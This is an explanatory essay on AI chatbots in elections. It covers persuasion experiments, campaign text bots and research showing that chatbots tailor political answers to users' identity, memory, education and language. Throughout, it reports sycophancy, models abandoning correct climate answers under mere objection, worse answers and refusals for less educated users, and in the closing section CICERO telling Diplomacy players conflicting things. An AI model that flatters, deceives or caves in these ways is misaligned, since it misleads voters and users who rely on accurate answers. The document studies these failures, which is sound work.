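The sceptical case is weakest for chatbots, because it was about falsehoods that someone has to push at an audience. A person who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline wants the truth, so a wrong answer can mislead them even if nobody is spreading it and they don't hope it is true. Their political loyalties won't protect them either, because a deadline isn't partisan. Chatbots can also sway opinions through conversation, which raises separate questions about persuasion.

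A high error rate in AI answers about voting doesn't prove a large effect on elections. Wrong dates and districts may affect supporters of all parties about equally, in which case people would lose their votes without any party benefiting. People misled by AI might also have found errors on ordinary websites instead. Researchers could learn more by asking non-voters what they had believed about the rules and where they had read it.

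### Real recordings that politicians call fake

Fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. Once voters know that AI can fake recordings, a politician can claim that a damaging but real recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. Thousands of people had been there, so reporters could easily refute him. It would be much harder to prove that a recording of a private conversation was real if only one person had recorded it.

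Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as false, in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real political scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician denied the story. The denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but it did little when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so people may find a denial of video evidence more believable now.

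Asking a chatbot is unlikely to settle such a dispute. Ahmed reports that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the media themselves.

Ridout worries that some voters will respond by deciding "I'm not going to believe anything". In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School similarly argues that AI is worsening an existing decline in Americans' trust in leading institutions to sort truth from falsehood. That decline began well before AI-made ads, so it can't by itself show how much AI has contributed.

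## Persuading voters in conversation

A chatbot can argue with voters and answer their objections, much as a canvasser does. In several large experiments, researchers have measured bigger effects from these conversations than anyone has shown for fake videos. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and perhaps few voters would do so outside an experiment.

### How a persuasion experiment works

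Researchers first ask people how strongly they agree with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly choose who will talk to a model that has instructions to argue for the statement. Everyone else forms a control group, which has no conversation or one about something unrelated. Afterwards both groups rate the statement again, and the effect is:

average agreement after the persuasive conversation − average agreement in the control group

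If the averages are 60 and 50, the conversation moved opinion by 10 points. Someone who goes from 25 to 35 still disagrees, so a 10-point change doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Some researchers also contact people again weeks or months later to see how much of the change lasted.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

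### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what each change added.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, freely available models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
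| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Model size had the clearest effect among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, size made no reliable difference, and two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. How a company trains a model can therefore matter more than making it ten times larger.

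Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But their reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service, so they haven't shown that someone could do this with a small model alone.

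### More claims, fewer of them true

Instructing the AI to use facts persuaded people more than seven alternative instructions, which included telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The researchers also had an AI model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. For GPT-4o's March 2025 version, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to use facts. Choosing replies for persuasiveness also lowered accuracy, but only by about 2 points.

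Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations with those settings contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is roughly:

22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, against 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9

The falsehoods don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones.

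False claims also barely reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness, because listeners rarely notice them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no relationship between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the speaker had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

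That study compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters. Speed seems to explain much of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

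In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same fact-heavy instruction and found that it did not make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok, but with GPT-5 the share of people the conversation won over fell from 20 in 100 to 11 in 100. GPT-5 did better when it could choose its own approach, which often included urging people to act, for instance by calling their representative.

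The two sets of results may be compatible, since a model can make many claims without being told to. But they weaken the idea that a persuasive chatbot must be inaccurate. If a model can persuade just as well without making as many factual claims, a campaign could use it to persuade voters without the extra errors.

### Voters in three countries

Most of these experiments concerned policies, but Hause Lin and colleagues tested opinions of real candidates in a Nature study before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They knew it would try to persuade them.

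*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Americans may have moved less because most already had firm views of Trump and Harris. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs supports this explanation. Few people would have had a settled opinion on the measure, and the effects there exceeded 10 points. Chatbots may therefore matter more in referendums and local races than in presidential elections.

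In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compares it with the finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. The models may have learned the difference from online text, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the errors appeared even though the models were told to stay factual.

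About a third of the American effect remained after a month. In the British study by Hackenburg and Tappin, 36% to 42% remained. In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 study with the debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations held shortly before the vote.

### Whether tailored arguments are the main danger

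Early warnings focused on tailored messages. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) described a possible "manipulation machine" that would identify each person's vulnerabilities and write political ads tailored to them.

The 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and Tappin's team measured is small compared with what these fears suggest. The team tried three methods of tailoring the chatbot's messages. The simplest gave the chatbot the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, while the most elaborate also used nine details, such as age and party, to train the reward model that chose the replies. No method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that a tailored message worked better than a single generic one.

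*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) takes the opposite view and describes a consensus on the "decisive role" of personalisation. It relies on an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher for GPT-4 with information about its opponent than for human debaters without it. That figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. *Successive Training Stages* can't separate the two effects either, because all its persuasive texts were personalised.

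Other recent evidence is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals in two experiments. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, and messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse in both. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages matched to personality or values have sometimes beaten generic ones, but that large studies found little benefit over a good generic prompt.

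A likely reason for the small benefit is that any conversation is already somewhat tailored. If a voter says she worries about rent, the chatbot can talk about rent without any prior information about her. Tailoring may also do more to get people's attention than to persuade them. In the Braunschweig phishing experiment, personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones, and political campaigns also have to get people to open a message.

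The experiments don't rule out a larger effect in future. A chatbot that someone has used every day for a year has far more information about them than a questionnaire could collect, and people may trust it more than they would a stranger. For now, the evidence gives more reason to worry about a chatbot that makes the same strong case to everyone than about one that tailors its case to each person.

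### From a changed opinion to a vote

A chatbot can affect an election only if people talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the cost of finding those people. In the first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of each increase remained a month later. The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot.

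The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of persuading them. For people who came through an unpaid invitation, that gives:

$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
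| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the ad only because Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its experimental effect in the real world, while the ad would keep 1% because viewers at home pay less attention. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess was 14%, which would reduce the cost of the ad to about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

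Applying the same discount to both probably underestimates chatbots, since someone who chooses to have a conversation pays more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video. But 100% is too high, because the researchers found that participants from the survey site engaged more readily with the chatbot than people who came through Meta. Newer models are more persuasive, but in Chen, Kalla and Le's 2026 study they were only about 1.5 to 2.3 times as effective as campaign ads, which wouldn't make up for a cost per person about 50 times higher.

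The "persuaded voters" in these estimates had changed their view of a policy, not necessarily their vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with chatbots made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that a chatbot's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on actions.

Lin and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for votes. Suppose a candidate is on course to lose by 10,000 votes, about the margin in Arizona in the 2020 presidential election. Each person who switches sides closes the gap by two votes, so the campaign needs about 5,000 people to switch. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand's estimate that about one in 25 Americans reported a change in voting intention. If a third of those changes lasted until election day, the campaign would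 need:

5,000 × 25 × 3 = 375,000 conversations with the rival's supporters

At about $3.70 each, these conversations would cost only $1.4 million. Finding the people would be harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, 42 million of the rival's supporters would have to see the ad, more than five times the population of Arizona. Even if the campaign held every conversation on the eve of the vote, before any of the effect faded, 14 million would have to see the ad.

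This calculation probably understates the difficulty. In the experiments, no rival campaign answered the chatbot's claims, and participants were paid for their time. The voters easiest to win over may also be the least interested in discussing politics with a machine. But a company that already runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to recruit anyone. It would have to make the chatbot argue for a side, since *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a large effect when models were instructed to do so and no detectable effect from ordinary informative conversation.

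### When persuasion is deception

Changing someone's mind isn't deceptive in itself. A chatbot that accurately explains a candidate's tax plan and answers objections fairly may win a vote without causing any false belief.

Selective truth is harder to judge. A chatbot could list a mayor's five worst decisions, all real, and leave out everything that went well. Rand warns in Waldron's article that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Under Tarsney's definition, this is deception if the voter would drop the resulting opinion after hearing the rest. Many campaign leaflets would also count as deceptive, but readers expect a leaflet to give one side. A voter who consults a chatbot for neutral information has no reason to allow for bias, so the same omissions are more misleading.

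False claims can be deceptive even when the campaign told the model to be truthful and no single error is a planned lie. If listeners believe false claims as readily as true ones, each invented fact still helps the campaign. A campaign that knows about these errors and keeps using the chatbot can hardly call them honest mistakes. Inaccurate claims became slightly more common when Hackenburg and Tappin's team selected replies for persuasiveness, and El and Zou found a similar side effect when they trained models to win simulated votes.

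A chatbot that makes only true claims can still deceive people by hiding who is speaking. Someone who thinks they are chatting with a neighbour, when a party or foreign government is paying for the conversation, is wrong about the speaker's motives. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested part of this by having the chatbot introduce itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human. It was equally persuasive either way. An "AI" label would let voters decide whether to have the conversation, but it probably wouldn't make the arguments less persuasive. Naming the sponsor might have more effect, because it tells voters what the speaker wants, but this experiment didn't test that.

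### Chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

Text messages give campaigns an easier way to start conversations, since they can write to voters directly and only need a reply. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train chatbots to sound like a candidate and text thousands of voters at once. The chatbots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns can use this information in later messages. Aaron Sheeks, who runs one of the companies, said many of his clients were candidates. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) found that campaigns were mostly using such texts to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

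People in the campaign texting business disagree about whether the chatbots will help. Some told NPR the chatbots would be revolutionary, while others said political texts are annoying with or without AI. These reports show that campaigns use the technology, but not how many votes it wins. A campaign could find out by having the chatbot text a random half of its list, sending ordinary messages to the rest, and surveying both groups. It would also learn how many people reply, which the experiments with paid participants can't measure.

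## How a chatbot comes to give different people different answers

Campaigns instruct their chatbots to take a side. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT usually has no such instructions, but it may still give two people who ask the same question answers that differ in emphasis, facts or conclusion. Such answers are tailored, meaning their substance changes with who is asking, not just their wording or level of detail.

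### From a cue to an answer

A chatbot can tailor its answers only to information that reaches the model. Users type some of it themselves, such as their job or political party, and their language, spelling and choice of words reveal more. Many products also personalise replies using stored or inferred facts about the user. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations even if the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory off, a model can often still access the user's full name, general location and usage data.

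Information about the user becomes part of the text that the model continues. Suppose two people ask why healthcare matters in the election. One person's text includes a note that the user owns a small business, while the other's includes a note that mentions a hospital job and a trade union. Writing for business owners tends to discuss different things from writing for union members, so a model that learned from both gives slightly different scores to the possible next words in each case.

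An answer that opens with the cost of insuring employees will probably keep focusing on costs, so a small difference at the start can change which facts are included. Preference training, which can reward agreement, may push the answer further towards what the user seems to think. All this can happen without the model labelling anyone a conservative or mentioning the note, so the user may have no sign that someone else would have received a different answer.

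*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) gives an example about healthcare. One answer listed six points of contention, including prescription prices, Medicare for All and women's reproductive rights. When the user had first said "I am a Republican", the answer focused on the party's opposition to the Affordable Care Act and its support for health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. The two answers would make a reader think of different things when voting, although nothing in either is obviously false.

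### When a different answer is a problem

Much adaptation to users is harmless or useful. A chatbot should answer a Spanish speaker in Spanish, explain inflation more simply to a ten-year-old than to an economist, and give voters in Texas and Ohio different registration deadlines. Each answer would be right, and people who compared them would see at once why the answers differed.

If a chatbot tells one user that a supplement cures anxiety and tells another that it doesn't, at least one of them has a wrong answer. On a question of opinion, such as gun control, neither answer has to be wrong, but both users may mistake theirs for a balanced judgment.

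Differences in emphasis are harder to judge. If a farmer asks about tariffs, an answer that starts with crop exports is more relevant to them. But if the chatbot left out the farms that had lost money because it knew the farmer supported the president, it would be choosing facts by what the farmer would like to be true rather than by what affects them. Someone who sees only one of these answers can't easily tell how its facts were chosen.

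### Stated identity

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran the first large test of how a user's stated identity affects a model's answers. The models tended to give the political opinions one would expect from the person described in a short biography. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran a similar test on six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and checked which party's supporters each model's answers resembled more. They changed only the sentence before the question, for example to "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

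| Who seems to be asking | Questions answered more like Democrats, range across six models |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models leaned left by default and right when the user introduced themselves as a Republican. Their answers barely changed when the user introduced themselves as a university researcher, so the models weren't reacting to just any introduction.

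On Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the Republican cue moved answers eight times as far as the Democratic one. The answers were already so close to the Democratic side that they had little room to move further that way, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that models are more inclined to please Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, and when asked to describe this unknown person, they nearly always described a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Some of the left-wing bias that earlier studies found in chatbots may therefore also be tailoring to an imagined academic. As Törnberg and Schimmel point out, though, a model's account of what someone wants isn't direct evidence of how it produces its answers.

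Few people open a conversation by declaring their party, and a model might take such an opening as a request for a party supporter's view. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) instead gave models the user's ideology as part of a biography, which is closer to how a chatbot's memory works. They created 2,700 fictional users by combining political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and had models answer election-survey questions on a five-point scale. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for models that anyone can download. The other four traits had little effect, so at least on these questions, the models didn't guess much about users' politics from traits such as age or race.

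Users also show their politics through their vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same questions in two versions, for example one about "undocumented migrants" and one about "illegal immigrants". The downloadable models switched sides on the issue in 16.9% of pairs, and three commercial models did so in 4.2%. GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9% of pairs when it had to choose from fixed options, but the commercial models switched in only 1.2% on average when they could write freely. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate how often users of these products get opposite verdicts. The two terms also imply different things about the people they describe, so some difference in the answers is reasonable.

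A user's stated party and stated opinion affect a model differently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having them comment on short news events that contained evidence for both sides. Some prompts added a description of the user's political group, some the user's opinion of the event, and some both. Three AI judges scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

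The model Kimi K2.5 gave comments up to 15.8 points further right for users from right-wing groups than for those from left-wing ones. When it was given only the user's opinion, it leaned slightly the other way, so a test that used only stated opinions would have rated it resistant to sycophancy. When a "committed conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi K2.5 still moved almost 7 points to the right, following the stereotype rather than the user's stated view. Llama 3.3 responded more to opinions than to groups, moving 10.3 points with the user's opinion and only 4.6 with the group.

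The judges also recorded how the comments became one-sided. The next table shows how often a comment gave one side's facts but left out the other's.

| What the model had about the user | Comments that left out one side's facts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Political group | 20% |
| Opinion | 28% |
| Both | 39% |

At this step, a cue about the user leads the model to leave information out. Fu and colleagues warn that slant based only on the user's group is harder to notice, because the comment still looks fairly balanced and the user hasn't expressed a view for it to echo. Their instructions probably strengthened this effect, since they asked the model for an opinion and told it not to mention the user's background. The AI judges' scores also matched human ratings only moderately well, so the direction of these shifts is more reliable than their size.

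In all these experiments the researchers supplied the label, but a chatbot product usually has to infer it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested a model using participants' own earlier conversations, and the participants rated how closely its explanations of ten political topics matched their views. The explanations matched users' views more closely only when the model could infer those views correctly. A chatbot may therefore give different political answers to someone who regularly argues about politics with it, but give someone who uses it for recipes and spreadsheets much the same answers as a stranger.

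### Education and fluency

Giving some users less accurate answers is more serious than giving them a different slant, because they get nothing in return for the lost accuracy. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, models answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately for "very uneducated" users. Park and colleagues give the example of the belief that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. A model could give an educated user the right answer but repeat the misconception to an uneducated one.

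Chatbots learn to give different people different answers during training. In online text, people who write as if they believe a myth often appear among others who believe it, so a model trained to continue such text will tend to answer as a believer would. Raters may add to the problem if they reward answers that fit the user. Both effects can arise without anyone deciding that less educated people deserve worse answers. Nobody has shown how much each contributes.

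Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT later called this pattern "targeted underperformance". They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 with questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a user biography that varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. Accuracy fell most for users who had little education and weren't native English speakers. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11% of questions from these users, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. It refused to answer questions about nuclear power or anatomy for some users but answered the same questions correctly for others.

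A user's education made almost no difference to the political stance of the newer models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, but a model can take the same stance with everyone and still make more mistakes for some users. The models in the MIT study are now several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. The biographies also stated the user's education. A real chatbot would usually have to infer it from grammar and spelling, which could weaken the effect or extend it to highly educated people who write English badly.

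### Disagreement

A user can change a chatbot's answer without revealing anything personal. The reply "I don't think that's right" becomes part of the text the model continues, and it is a strong hint about what the user would like to read next.

UNESCO and University College London tested whether chatbots keep to correct answers when users challenge them, for a report on climate information that they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged answers that 15 models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting invented evidence. Every model gave up correct answers, and some endorsed claims such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false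 climate information*, reports that accuracy dropped by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed.

In the report, about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. A drop of 31 to 35 points suggests that roughly a third of all answers changed. Of every 100 correct answers, then, about 26 would have changed after a single objection, about 7 more would have changed under further pressure, and about 67 would not have changed.

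The timing matters because changing an answer isn't always a fault. A careful person might reconsider after a climate scientist presents new data, and a model can't check whether the scientist or the data is real. But most of the changes took only a bare objection, which contains no evidence.

Newer models may do better. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes an informal test in which the presenter Mikah Sargent told GPT-6 three times that Sydney was Australia's capital, or hinted at it, and three times that 51 was a prime number. It kept to the right answer each time. He also described a quarrel between two friends, once as Alex, who had cancelled dinner at short notice, and once as Jordan, whose birthday it was. GPT-6 blamed Alex both times. But after "Alex" objected twice without adding any facts about the dinner, it said Alex was "only slightly" more in the wrong.

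A trial with two easy facts and one argument can't outweigh a test of 15 models, and three objections may be too few to make a chatbot give way. TWiT.tv also mentions research by Tianyu Jiang and colleagues, who had another AI system play a mistaken user for up to 25 turns and found that the chatbot gave way in more conversations as they went on. A chatbot with this weakness does the most harm to people who are confident and wrong. Someone who vaguely believes climate change is natural will probably accept the chatbot's first, correct answer, while someone who is sure of it will argue until the chatbot agrees.

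### The language of the question

A chatbot's factual accuracy can vary with the user's language. The UNESCO report tested five models in 13 languages, and on average they answered 88.6% of climate questions correctly in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The error rate in Swahili was nearly twice that in English (21.7% against 11.4%). Models have much less Swahili text to learn from, so the gap most likely comes from a lack of knowledge, not an attempt to suit the user. Under Park and colleagues' definition, it would be error rather than deception, but it still leaves people who ask the same question with different information.

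Political disputes bring in another cause, because the text available in each language may favour a different side. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. Ten statements favoured Russia's side, for example that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and ten matching statements favoured Ukraine's. He then calculated:

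balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

The result can run from −100, complete agreement with Ukraine's side, to +100.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

On average, the models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but Russian and Ukrainian speakers would get noticeably different degrees of support for it. Answers tended to be less pro-Ukrainian in the languages of countries where people view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries).

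Chupilkin suggests that the training text may include wartime propaganda in many languages, but he didn't trace any of it there. Ordinary news and discussion would also differ between countries. A simpler explanation for part of the range may be that the model handles some languages poorly. Its ratings of both kinds of statement may then drift towards the middle, which would move the balance towards zero even without a pro-Russian bias. That could apply to Sango, which has little text online, but hardly to Russian or Mandarin.

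The language of a question can change a chatbot's answer, but the answer doesn't always favour the country where that language is spoken. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on disputes in East Asia, including the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and the Japanese call Takeshima. Questions in Korean often got answers that matched Korea's position. Questions in Japanese rarely got answers that matched Japan's, and many of the replies were neutral or supported Korea's claim. The form of the question also mattered, as open questions often produced non-committal answers. A Korean and a Japanese user could therefore get conflicting answers about who owns the islands, but the Japanese user would be less likely to get an answer that matched their own country's position.

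### What ChatGPT told 160 voters

Most of these experiments used invented users and sent their questions to the models through software, without the memory and other features of the finished product. The Center for Information Technology Policy instead studied real people's ChatGPT accounts between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterms. Its 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. They first answered questions about their party, ideology and voting plans. The researchers didn't give these answers to ChatGPT, so any information it had about a participant's politics could only have come from that person's own use of it.

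Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions to ChatGPT from their accounts. Political scientists had selected the questions, which covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was how the tariffs had affected the country. Another was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race, given that the user cared most about the cost of living. The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

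Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Their inputs didn't show which answers came from accounts with memory on.

The repetition is necessary because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. Suppose a Democrat gets an answer rated −1 with memory on and one rated 0 with memory off. It looks as if memory moved the answer towards the user's party, but two answers with memory off might have differed by just as much. The second answer without memory shows how large a gap chance produces by itself, and the effect of memory is whatever remains after subtracting it:

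effect of memory = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers without memory

The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings are spread. It is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it shows only that memory changed the slant of answers, not in which direction. The researchers also found that answers with memory on were closer to the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.05).

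Both numbers are small. The Princeton researchers say that 0.12 standard deviations is roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. The shift towards the user's party is then about:

0.10 × (0.1 / 0.12) ≈ 0.08 points

That is as if one answer in twelve had moved one step towards the user's party and the rest hadn't moved. If the shift was equally large for both parties, personalisation put Democrats' and Republicans' answers about 0.17 points apart, or 3% of the length of the scale. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, the liberal and conservative biographies moved GPT-6 Luna's answers apart by 17% of the scale used there. The models, questions and scales differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a stated ideology in an experiment seems to have a much larger effect than the memory of an ordinary account.

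No single user could notice such a shift. In the worst case, repeated answers to one question would vary as much as the whole set of answers does. Telling a shift of 0.10 standard deviations from chance, at the usual 5% threshold, would then take about:

(1.96 × √2 / 0.10)² ≈ 770 pairs of answers

The √2 is included because the difference between two answers varies more than a single answer does. The true number is probably lower, since answers to the same question have more in common than answers to different questions. Even so, a screenshot of conflicting answers given to two friends proves very little.

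The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, as the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources used. Outright voting recommendations can't explain it, since ChatGPT gave one in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for advice. This fits the process described above, in which personal information changes which facts the chatbot selects well before it changes the verdict.

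The average may hide larger effects. ChatGPT had little information for tailoring its answers to participants who had never discussed politics with it, and if most were like that, the shift for the rest would have to be well above 0.10. Turning memory off also doesn't remove the user's name and location, so the comparison doesn't measure any tailoring based on those. On the other hand, people who agree to install a research extension may use ChatGPT more than most, and it may have more stored about them. The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change.

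### Operators who want different answers

In the cases so far, nobody asked the chatbot to tell people different things, but the company or campaign that runs it easily could. The operator writes the system prompt, and its software often has the user's location, purchases or party registration. The operator could write a separate prompt for each group, or one prompt with a rule for each. A candidate's chatbot could then tell tenants that she supports rent control and tell landlords that she has no plans for it.

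It is well established that operators can give a chatbot a political slant. Fu and colleagues also used the system prompt to give five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. The assigned character explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the slant of the models' comments, and in three of the models it mattered more than the user's political group. It barely changed how much the user's own identity or opinion affected the answer, so an operator's slant would add to the usual tailoring. In their American experiment, Hause Lin and colleagues gave some voters a chatbot that argued for Trump and others one that argued for Harris, though all the voters knew it would try to persuade them.

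Operators have also changed a public chatbot's political answers through its instructions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had altered the system prompt without permission. But the change affected users in general and wasn't aimed at particular groups.

Campaigns have told different groups contradictory things without chatbots. A group called Future Coalition PAC did this with online ads before the 2024 US election. In parts of Michigan with many Muslim voters, the ads presented Kamala Harris as a loyal friend of Israel, while in Jewish areas of Pennsylvania they presented her as siding with the Palestinians.

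An AI system has told different people conflicting things without instructions to lie, although only in a game. Park and colleagues describe how CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend England there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that it was ready to attack. CICERO sent each player the message that helped it win, and the deception worked only because the players couldn't read each other's messages.

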